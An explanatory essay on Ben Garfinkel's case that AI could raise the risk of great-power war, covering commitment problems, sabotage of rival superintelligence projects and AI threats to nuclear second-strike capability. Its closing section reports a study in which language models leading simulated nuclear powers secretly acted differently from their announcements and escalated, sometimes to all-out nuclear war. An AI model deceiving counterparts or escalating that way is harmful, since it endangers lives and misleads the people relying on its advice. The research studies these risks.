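# Ben Garfinkel on AI and great-power war as a reason to prioritise AI

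## Garfinkel's argument and his two reservations

Ben Garfinkel researches the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2018 he gave a talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, at EA Global London, a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out by evidence and argument where money and careers do the most good. Some of the movement's leading organisations recommended AI as one of the best areas for both, and Garfinkel examined three arguments for that view. One was that AI could raise the risk of war between great powers, states with global interests and the military strength to defend them against rivals. He found this plausible and important, but he thought hardly anyone had researched it, and he doubted that most of the instability people feared would affect the distant future. His text appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, in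 February 2019.

Garfinkel studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale, then worked on AI governance at Oxford. War later became one of his main subjects. He now directs GovAI, an AI governance organisation. Its staff page, *Ben Garfinkel*, lists the causes of war among his research interests and describes his Oxford doctoral thesis on the role of economic growth in promoting international security.

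When Garfinkel spoke in 2018, the effective altruism movement had not yet committed heavily to AI. By his figures, only about 5% of the grants from the Open Philanthropy Project, the leading grant-maker in the area, went to risks from AI, and most people in community surveys did not rank AI first. But interest was rising fast, and he thought it was a good time to check the reasons for prioritising AI. The movement has since shifted a long way toward AI. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a later opinion essay, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety.

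### Leverage, and the Englishman of 1780

In his talk, Garfinkel assumes longtermism, the view that effects on future generations matter most, or among the most, in choosing what to work on. Given this view, a simple argument for working on AI is that technology will make the long-run future very different from the present, and AI is likely to change it more than other technologies will.

Garfinkel accepted more or less all of the premises but denied that the conclusion follows. A technology can transform the world without giving anyone a way to influence how the transformation turns out. He asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well and wants his efforts to have a lasting, foreseeable effect on today's world. It is not clear he could have done much. He lacks leverage, which is the ability to push something that could go either way towards a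 lasting and foreseeably good outcome.

In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) asked Garfinkel what an altruist during the industrial revolution might have tried. He suggested that such a person could have favoured one country over another for the leading role, helped inventions to spread, or tried to speed up growth in general. None of these ideas convinced him. England's dominance had faded two centuries later, and the institutions of the time may have been too hard for any individual or organisation to influence.

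Garfinkel gave a fuller explanation that July in a written question session on the EA Forum, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, using the much older shift from foraging to farming as his example. He described the world at that time as "anarchic" in the international relations sense, meaning that it contained many communities with divergent interests and little ability to coerce one another or make binding promises. If a practice gave an edge, some group would eventually adopt it, and the others had to follow or lose influence. Farming therefore spread even though some evidence suggests that people often preferred to forage. In a later short post, he generalised that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as competitive pressure or random drift stays strong.

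This is a difficulty for people who worry about AI and war, because their worry starts from competition between states. When states compete more strongly, the danger looks more plausible, but any one group can do less to change the outcome.

However, preventing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, differs from improving an industrial revolution. It would clearly be good, and the effect would last. A forum commenter on Garfinkel's text raised this objection to the comparison with 1780, arguing that an AI accident might kill everyone, whereas early industry posed no such threat. The commenter was discussing accidents, but the same point would apply to a sufficiently destructive war.

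### The case from instability

Garfinkel examined three arguments about where, concretely, the leverage might be, which he called instability, lock-in and accidents. Lock-in is the possibility that decisions about the design or governance of AI systems will persist for centuries, as the US Constitution has. He thought truly irreversible decisions were unlikely any time soon. The accidents argument is that engineers may fail to make very capable systems behave as intended, and that in the extreme case such a failure could derail civilisation. Most of the published writing on accidents was *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Garfinkel thought this writing relied too much on toy examples and on a single system making a massive jump in ability.

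The instability argument is that AI deserves priority because it could raise the risk of permanently damaging conflict or collapse, especially great-power war. Garfinkel began by saying that countries will very likely compete for AI's economic and military benefits, as they already do to some extent, and that this competition may intensify as AI's applications become more valuable. He then described several ways it could end badly.

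AI could change the balance of power between countries, and many scholars of international security think conflict is especially likely during such transitions, partly because a declining state may prefer to fight while it still can. New military technology could also make accidental escalation more likely, or favour offence over defence. In the later interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel added that AI might help one country find an adversary's nuclear missiles and submarines, which would weaken the adversary's ability to retaliate after a first strike. Rapid change also makes misperception and miscalculation more likely, as governments struggle to use unfamiliar technology well and to understand what their adversaries are doing with it. Unemployment or inequality could damage domestic institutions and so add to instability abroad. His last concern was terrorism, since some applications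 might let small groups do a great deal of harm.

The list's items about terrorism and domestic institutions do not require a war between great powers. Garfinkel was more selective in *Potential Existential Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a slide deck from 2019 or 2020, where he called great-power war probably the most salient of these concerns from a long-term perspective. He also distinguished two ways in which instability could matter to the far future. It could do permanent damage itself, which is the only one of the two in the talk, or it could leave humanity less able to manage other existential risks.

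In the talk, Garfinkel spoke of "competition" and never of an arms race, which is a narrower term for a rapid and competitive build-up of weapons by rivals reacting to each other. States can compete over AI through trade, research and industrial policy without an arms race, and a shift in economic power could still unsettle them. Much of his argument would therefore hold even if there were evidence that no AI arms race exists.

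He did not set the argument out step by step. The following is a reconstruction, which draws its last step from his remarks on leverage and on how to compare areas of work:

1. States will compete over AI.
2. This competition, and the uses of AI that come out of it, will raise the risk of great-power war.
3. Such a war could do permanent damage to humanity's prospects.
4. Work on AI now can foreseeably reduce that risk, and does so well compared with other work.

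Someone who cares only about the present could stop after step 2, since a great-power war would be terrible whatever happened afterwards. The longtermist conclusion also requires steps 3 and 4.

### What the two reservations do to the argument

Garfinkel treated competition over AI as likely and already under way. His first reservation was about whether that competition would raise the risk of war. He said that nobody knows how worried to be, because hardly anyone has done the research, and that nobody should take it for granted that AI will be destabilising at all. He was unsure of the direction of the effect as well as its size. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, he said people had often put these risks forward in short articles, like those on the defence website *War on the Rocks*, but seldom in depth.

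Garfinkel's second reservation is about how much of the instability that AI might cause would do permanent damage. Plenty of instability might have no effect that lasts through the generations. He gave the example of a mid-sized war by historical standards, which might well have no large long-run effect, though he admitted that this was a somewhat callous way to look at it. The bar for a longtermist to prioritise instability could therefore be quite high. He didn't rule out that a war could meet it, and said in the interview that nuclear weapons make permanent damage from a great-power war more plausible than it was in the past.

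A rough formula shows how the two doubts combine. Let *p* be the amount by which AI raises the probability of a great-power war, *d* the chance that such a war permanently damages humanity's prospects (by either of the routes in his slides), and *r* the share of the added risk that work on AI could remove. The long-run benefit of the work is about *p* × *d* × *r*. Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds five percentage points to the probability of war and that one such war in a hundred does permanent damage. The added existential risk is 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. If everyone working on the problem together could remove a hundredth of that, they would avert a 1 in 200,000 chance of catastrophe. Given how much is at stake, a longtermist might still think that a good use of a few hundred careers. But Garfinkel's first reservation is that *p* could be zero or negative, in which case the instability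 argument gives no reason to worry about AI. His second is that *d* may be small for most of the conflicts people have in mind.

The story of the Englishman and an exchange in the interview both address the fourth step directly, which neither reservation does. Lempel asked whether AI is clearly the thing to work on for someone who mainly wants to prevent war. Garfinkel replied that other efforts, such as work on relations between the United States and China, might plausibly offer more leverage.

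Ignorance about *p* is not a reason to relax, either. In another forum post, Garfinkel imagined people first hearing of a possible threat to human survival and giving it, say, a 10% chance of being real. About nine times in ten, studying it properly would leave them less worried. With threats that are hard to study, this never happens, so they stay worried. He was writing about AI systems with the wrong goals, but the reasoning also applies to AI and war. Someone can rationally keep that risk near the top of their list while thinking that a clearer understanding would probably reassure them. The obvious remedy is research, which he called for in 2018.

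Garfinkel ranked work on AI safety and governance high in any case. He knew of no "slam-dunks" for improving the long-run future in any area, so he didn't count the lack of decisive arguments against AI in particular. He thought AI at least offered plausible ways to have a lasting effect. It was also extremely neglected. He estimated that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on its technical safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind. For these reasons he put it "head and shoulders" above most areas, but he said that how much of its resources the movement should commit to AI depended on arguments nobody had yet worked out in detail.

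By the time of the interview, he was making finer practical distinctions. He was comfortable with machine learning researchers going into AI safety, but not with telling someone more interested in biology and pandemic risk to switch. He was comparing AI with the best alternatives for a longtermist, such as work on pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. He had no doubts about prioritising AI over what society at large spends its money on. He believed that the makers of *The Boss Baby*, a 2017 animated film, had spent more on producing and marketing it than anyone had ever spent on long-term AI safety and governance research, and he thought the field deserved at least five times the film's budget.

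### Justification drift

Near the end of the talk, Garfinkel described a pattern he called justification drift, in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons for the interest keep changing. He said the community's members should treat this as a "check engine light", a possible sign of motivated reasoning. He had some reasons to expect it among effective altruists. AI is fun to talk about, and interest in it had become part of the community's culture. Sceptical AI researchers rarely took the time to read and rebut the arguments, and people who try to influence the far future get almost no feedback on how they are doing.

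An audience member asked Garfinkel whether he had seen it happen. He said he had, partly in himself. Concern about accidents had first drawn him to AI, but he now put relatively more emphasis on instability. He said this change might have been sensible, but it was something of a warning sign.

Others noticed the same shift in the field. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, traced how the early case, built on sudden jumps in ability and on systems with the wrong goals, had given way to a range of newer arguments, including one about great-power war. Proponents had generally worked out these newer arguments in less detail, and Adamczewski judged that the dangers unrelated to misaligned goals, including war, were rarely existential in scale. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, counted at least six distinct arguments for prioritising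 AI safety after a single conference.

When something prompts people to change their reasons, the change is ordinary learning. Ngo suggested in its defence that people who worried about nuclear weapons in the 1930s, before anyone had built one, might have given quite different reasons from one another and would still have been right to worry. The change looks worse when the new argument is less developed than the one it replaces, or when no new evidence explains the timing. Garfinkel was uneasy about the timing of the community's changes of mind, including his own. Arguments for gradual AI progress had done much to change minds since about 2017, yet many of them could have been published more than a decade earlier, and some had been. He concluded that something had gone wrong in the community's reasoning, but was not sure what.

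The best way to tell whether someone is learning or defending a fixed conclusion is to check whether they become less worried overall when their main argument weakens. They usually should, unless a new argument justifies the same level of worry. Someone defending a conclusion will replace each failed argument with another of about the same weight. Lempel and colleagues interviewed Garfinkel for 80,000 Hours, which published the interview in July 2020, nine months to a year after the first recording. Lempel asked how much less weight he now put on the case for AI risk than a year and a half before, and Garfinkel said a lot less. His estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen to roughly a tenth of what it had been. His concern about other ways AI could matter in the long run had gone up "a decent amount", but not enough to compensate.

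So his overall concern fell, which is not what we would expect from motivated reasoning. The fall also means that his shift towards instability was partly relative. When one worry shrinks to a tenth of its size, the others make up a larger share of the total, even if nobody has found new reasons for them. Garfinkel's concern about the other routes did grow, but he never said how much of that growth was about war. He came closest to giving an overall figure in the question session of July 2020, when he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next century, by any route, at between 0.1% and 1%. He considered that more than enough to justify a lot of work.

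In the same session, Garfinkel said that the more gradual AI progress turns out to be, the more instability matters relative to safety failures. He still thought safety was the more tractable problem, because some amount of hard technical research would probably solve it, while some of the political dangers might be solvable only with international institutions far stronger than any that have existed.

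## Whether competition over AI gives states a reason to fight

Garfinkel's first step, that states will compete over AI, is easy to accept. The danger depends on what they are competing for. People use "AI race" to mean general competition over the technology, an arms race in military AI, or a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). A country can take part in one of these and stay out of the others.

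### What the United States and China are competing for

The two countries compete over AI in general. The US government titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

It is harder to establish that states are in an AI arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars in this field tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy, but they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. In 2021 the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that no such race was under way, because spending on military AI was growing far more slowly than weapons spending does in an arms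 race.

Scharre wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Both sides in that war have since used AI for targeting and in drones, and one Ukrainian system flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week. Militaries elsewhere have moved money into autonomous weapons. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe these changes but still take Scharre's objection seriously. Much of the new spending may be ordinary modernisation that states would have carried out regardless of what their rivals did.

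The evidence for a race to superintelligence is weaker still. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues found it "far from clear" that the American and Chinese governments were in such a race. Secrecy and technology controls had not reached the level of the nuclear arms race, and Washington had repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. China was not talking or acting, at least in public, as if it meant to build superintelligence first. But public behaviour is poor evidence about a secret programme. American companies are also openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work, and in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race could start one, if China comes to believe it has no choice but to race.

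The first step in Garfinkel's argument holds because it requires only general competition over AI, whereas the most alarming accounts of how AI could lead to war depend on a race to superintelligence.

### Whether arms races lead to war

Rivals often arm against each other before a war, but it is hard to tell whether the arming caused the war, because they may have armed in the expectation of fighting. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, pointed out that earlier statistical studies could not separate the arms races that provoked conflict from those that deterred it. A study that picks its cases from disputes, for instance, will miss any race that prevented a dispute. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, proposes asking whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself. If it is, stopping it would not make the state safer.

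According to Kempkey and colleagues, arms races are most dangerous between states that are already rivals, as the United States and China are. Their study, published in August 2026, is about whether smaller wars make great-power war more likely as AI improves. They are almost certain that wars like the one in Ukraine speed up the development and spread of military AI. They consider the resulting increase in the risk of great-power war "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". Cheap drones have made massed armoured attacks ruinously expensive, which favours the defender, and an arms race can end in stable deterrence. This judgement covers only arms racing that smaller wars encourage, not AI's whole effect on the risk of war.

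Kempkey and colleagues also looked at proxy wars, in which great powers back opposite sides. The Cold War had dozens, and none became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They put this down to good crisis management, helped by direct lines of communication and by having hours to decide. They think AI could erode those advantages, though it could also improve early warning. They expect proxy wars to add somewhat to the danger, perhaps only slightly.

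### Fearon's puzzle

Weapons and fear do not fully explain why states fight. War takes lives and money, so there should nearly always be a deal that both sides would prefer. If two countries could foresee how a war would end, they could agree to that result in advance and avoid the losses. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a classic article by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), sets out this puzzle. It argues that an explanation of war must show what stopped the two sides from finding a better deal, as well as how a state could gain from fighting.

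Fearon set aside irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while their people suffer its harms, though he thought the second kind very important in practice. He found two convincing explanations for why rational states fight. The first is that each government has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later. He was less persuaded that states fight because some prizes are impossible to divide, since they can usually compensate each other in some other way.

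AI could make both problems worse. Governments can count missiles and photograph data centres, but they can't easily see what a rival's software can do. A cyberattack might also have crippled one side's forces without that side knowing. Rendall and colleagues conclude that two states could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

The commitment problem explains preventive war, which a state starts now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Fearon thought the common explanation, that declining powers attack because they are declining, was incomplete. The rising power does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has every reason to offer concessions, now and in the future. But it may not keep its promises once it is strong, and no higher authority can force it to.

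### A worked example

Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1 per period over ten periods, such as the revenue from a disputed territory. The winner of a war would take all of it for good, but each side would lose 0.1 per period to the damage. B has a 50% chance of winning today, so it expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period from fighting now, or 4 in total.

Suppose both sides know that AI will raise A's chance of winning to 90% from the second period on. A could then expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per period from a war, so it won't accept a deal that gives it less. A can offer B the whole stake in the first period, but B can get at most 0.2 in each of the other nine. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 to B, which is less than B expects from fighting in the first period, so B fights.

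Each side gets 4 from war but would get 5 if A could commit to an equal split for all ten periods. However, B knows that A will be able to demand more from the second period on.

The result depends heavily on the numbers:

| What happens to A's chance of winning | B's payoff from fighting now | B's best payoff from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 90% | 4 | 2.8 | War |
| Jumps to about 77% | 4 | 4 | Tipping point |
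| Jumps to 60% | 4 | 5.5 | Peace |
| Rises by 5 points a period, reaching 90% in period nine | 4 | 5.95 | Peace |
| Jumps to 90%, but nuclear retaliation makes fighting now cost B 0.45 per period | 0.5 | 2.8 | Peace |

A moderate shift in power does not cause a war here, and neither does a large but slow one, because A can compensate B along the way. Garfinkel thought that gradual AI progress would make instability matter more relative to accidents, but gradual progress makes this particular cause of war less likely.

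In the last row, A's ability to retaliate today deters B, because B would rather accept a bad deal later than suffer a nuclear attack now.

The example is greatly simplified. It assumes that each state is a single rational actor that forecasts the future correctly, that B cannot catch up in AI, and that B cannot choose an attack smaller than all-out war. It also sets the value of losing at zero, but a government that expects a stronger rival to overthrow it might consider that outcome much worse and take bigger risks to prevent it.

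### Attacking to stop a rival's superintelligence

Superintelligence might produce the sudden, large shift that the example depends on. If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, a small lead could quickly become a huge one. The leading state might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could impose its will on all its rivals.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that before that happens, rivals will threaten sabotage by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by bombing data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it "may soon exist". They deny that they are calling for attacks, and think the threat, if governments manage it carefully, would discourage dangerous AI projects and prevent escalation.

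Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use similar reasoning against people who want the United States to race because they assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If those assumptions are right, the paper argues, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three cases. Its rivals might not have noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. It might hide its project, but this is unlikely to work when the project needs so much energy, equipment and staff. Or its rivals might think they could well win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to slow down for safety.

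Katzke and Futerman assume the decisive advantage for the sake of argument and do not show that it would exist. Their evidence that states would attack is also weak. They cite a war game in which states that were falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but the players faced no real risk of losing cities. Their answer to the problem of nuclear retaliation is that a rival might believe it could keep a limited attack from escalating. In the worked example, that belief reduces the losses B expects from fighting and makes war attractive again.

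The researcher Oscar Delaney puts numbers on the case for sabotage. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and breaks the argument into three claims:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70% likely).
2. If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
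3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, restrains the United States. War would mostly occur in the other case, where China acts and the United States refuses to back down, which on the same figures has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. Even then, some outcomes would be peaceful, since the United States might carry on in better-protected data centres.

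Delaney also lists objections. China might expect to catch up quickly, perhaps by stealing the leading models, and so have little reason to attack. There is no obvious moment to act, because AI capabilities grow gradually and the United States could keep each step small. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter, and that a saboteur could start with minor cyberattacks to show what it won't tolerate.

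Sabotage might also only postpone the problem. In the worked example, if an attack delays A's jump to 90% until period three, then in period two B can expect 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 from war and at most 1 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.6 from peace, so it still fights. A delay helps only if the two sides use it to reach a verifiable agreement, or if B uses it to catch up.

The threat of sabotage works only while AI projects stay vulnerable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security must be good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that if companies protect their systems too well, missile strikes would be the only threat left, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

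Rendall and colleagues doubt that preventive war is likely under present conditions. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. They would expect this to change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and they note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They also argue that because a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, an AI race could make a crisis there more likely to end in war, even if no one ever gains a decisive advantage.

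Nobody has a good way to determine how likely a preventive attack is. States have never faced this situation, and estimates vary enormously. It is more practical to ask what would make an attack less likely.

### Faster development, or restraint by the leader

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks faster AI development could reduce the risk of conflict. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection for the think tank RAND, she argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason and plan across many fields. During that period, governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. Moving through it quickly, with enough openness for others to follow progress, would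 leave less room for miscalculation. AGI itself could then help governments predict how an adversary would react to a move.

Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Many experts now expect it within a decade, so the uncertain period may be short even if nobody tries to shorten it. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

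Her proposal also addresses only private information, but A and B in the worked example know everything about each other and still fight. Greater openness could bring an attack forward by letting B see that the jump is coming. Faster development could make the jump more sudden.

Restraint by the leading state is meant to solve the commitment problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could promise this publicly, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. But a government that planned to dominate its rivals could make the same promise and wait. The damage to its reputation would have to outweigh the gains from domination, and a country with a decisive advantage might not care much about its reputation. Its intentions could also change after an election,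 or because it had become so powerful.

A stronger approach is to make aggression difficult or impossible in advance. For instance, developers could train AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build replacement systems that lack this rule. Delaney raises this possibility but suspects that the United States would be reluctant to constrain itself so tightly.

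Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would abuse it. The worked example supports their view. Let *s* be the probability that A gains its 90% advantage and uses it to demand more. Otherwise A still accepts 0.4 per period, as it would today, and B can get 0.6. B's best payoff from peace is 1 + 9 × (0.6 − 0.4*s*), which is more than 4 whenever *s* is below two-thirds. Good enough terms can therefore keep the peace if there is a little more than a one-in-three chance that A will lack the advantage or won't use it to demand more.

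## Whether military AI makes crises more dangerous

Garfinkel also worried about wars that neither side plans. Two governments that would both rather avoid fighting can still get into a crisis, over Taiwan for example, and military AI could make it harder to get out.

### Finding the other side's nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed states deter one another through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. They protect it by putting some missiles on submarines, which are hard to find, and others on trucks that can keep moving. If both sides trust their second-strike capability, they have little incentive to strike first or escalate a crisis, a condition called strategic stability. War can still happen, but the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that it should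 happen only if a government deliberately chooses it.

Horowitz describes how AI might undermine second-strike capability, as Garfinkel feared in his 2020 interview. Drones would follow mobile launchers on land, and sensors would listen for submarines at narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Software would combine the data quickly enough to track both in near real time. A country that could do this might believe it could destroy almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack.

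*AI and International Security*, a 2026 paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI, imagines that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. A decade later, the field would have advanced as far as it would in a century at today's pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deployed, undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The paper assumes the tenfold figure rather than forecasting it, and stresses how uncertain the technology is. Faster research could also produce quieter submarines and better decoys.

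Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would make a disarming strike reliable. In his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, he points out that the attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment, in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. Even one surviving launcher could destroy a city, so the attacker would need to destroy them all. If a country has 50 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. To raise that to 95%, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

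The defender can make the task even harder. Fearon suggests using decoys, keeping bombers in the air and disconnecting command systems from outside networks. Submarines could patrol large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy anti-submarine forces. Horowitz also notes that a truck may have moved by the time a missile arrives, and that watching the oceans would take huge numbers of sensors, better batteries and better ways to communicate underwater.

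*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) argues that a large AI lead could nevertheless let one nuclear power disarm another. Much depends on whether the other side could adapt in time. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces, and that politics and organisation would affect how fast the other side responded. Submarines stay in service for decades, so a sudden improvement in detecting them could leave a country exposed for years.

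Horowitz also says that tracking would become a greater risk if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected it to take about 45 years for AI to do mathematical research. AI can already do this, but progress in software does not necessarily lead to better batteries.

Fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if no such strike would work. Suppose a government counts peace as no loss, being struck first as a loss of 100, and striking first as a loss of 80, because many of its rival's missiles would survive to retaliate. It expects to lose less by striking first only if it thinks the chance of an imminent attack is above 80%. If it believes that, with AI tracking, striking first would mean a loss of only 40, that threshold falls to 40%. The rival can do the same calculation, which gives it more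 reason to expect an attack and to strike early itself.

Fearon thinks this kind of mutual fear, in an intense crisis or at the start of a war, is a more likely danger than a planned attack. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what the technology can do.

A frightened government might also protect its weapons in ways that make accidents more likely. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review* that includes Horowitz's article, gives several examples. The government might decide to launch as soon as it receives warning of an attack, before any warhead has landed, or authorise field commanders to launch without further orders.

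### Attack and defence in a conventional war

AI could also change the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to seize territory compared with defending it. Fearon guesses that AI would favour defence, because attackers have to cross ground, where better surveillance and targeting make them easier to hit, as has already happened with drones in Ukraine. The threat of hacking could also discourage complicated operations by leaving each side unsure that its own systems would work.

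But an early lead could still help an attacker. Fearon notes that Chinese missiles already threaten American forces in the western Pacific, and that AI targeting could help China disable those forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He thinks that with time, the United States could protect them better.

A conventional advantage matters less against a nuclear-armed opponent. In his chapter, Fearon compares great-power conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which size and strength matter most. He sees conflicts between nuclear powers as more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still accept more of that risk if it cares enough about the outcome. Better weapons therefore wouldn't let one nuclear power safely conquer another, but a crisis over something both sides value highly could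 still end in nuclear war.

### Less time to decide

Militaries want AI partly because it would let them act faster than an opponent. If two countries' autonomous drones met over disputed waters, one side's software could misclassify an unusual manoeuvre as an attack and fire. The other side's software could fire back, and both countries would have taken losses before any officer understood what had happened. It is hard to convince a rival that a software failure was an accident. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war within hours may rush decisions about nuclear weapons, or loosen their control over those weapons in advance.

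Horowitz gives reasons to doubt that governments would let this happen. Leaders like to keep control of escalation, and militaries want weapons that work. Nuclear war plans already allow for stress and short deadlines, because states mostly expect to consider using nuclear weapons when a conventional war is going badly. The roundtable's introduction adds that advanced weapons have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation in Ukraine. This is only mildly reassuring about great-power war, since NATO and Russian forces have not fought each other directly there.

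AI could also give leaders false warnings. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. That system did not use machine learning, but an AI replacement could make mistakes too. Its developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there have been hardly any real ones. An adversary might also try to fool it.

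If the new system were right nearly all the time, a future Petrov would find it harder to overrule because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Some followed the aid's advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were completely reliable.

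### Promises to keep humans in control

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have made some kind of statement that only humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on this principle in November 2024.

It is unclear how binding these statements are. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments find it relatively easy to disavow an AI that decides on its own to launch, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

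The principle also doesn't stop a government from using AI to detect missiles, judge an enemy's intentions and draw up the options. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that if a country's policy is to launch on warning, its leader may have only minutes to decide. The leader may then have little to go on besides the AI's assessment. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) found that the US government had no guidance to constrain the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

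Some governments might also see an advantage in automation, because a threat to retaliate is more believable if no human can back down at the last moment. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The Soviet Union developed a partly automated retaliation system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the general staff, it would give local commanders the authority to launch. Experts disagree about whether it ever fully entered service.

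Horowitz expects automation to appeal most to states that doubt their second-strike capability, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan. It may also appeal to autocrats who don't trust their soldiers to obey a launch order. States with secure submarines can most easily promise to keep humans in control, but they also have the least reason to automate.

### AI advice in simulated crises

Even if humans make every decision, they may ask AI systems for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three language models behaved as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear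 war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one without telling the opponent.

The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear alerts, posturing or demonstrations | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
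| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

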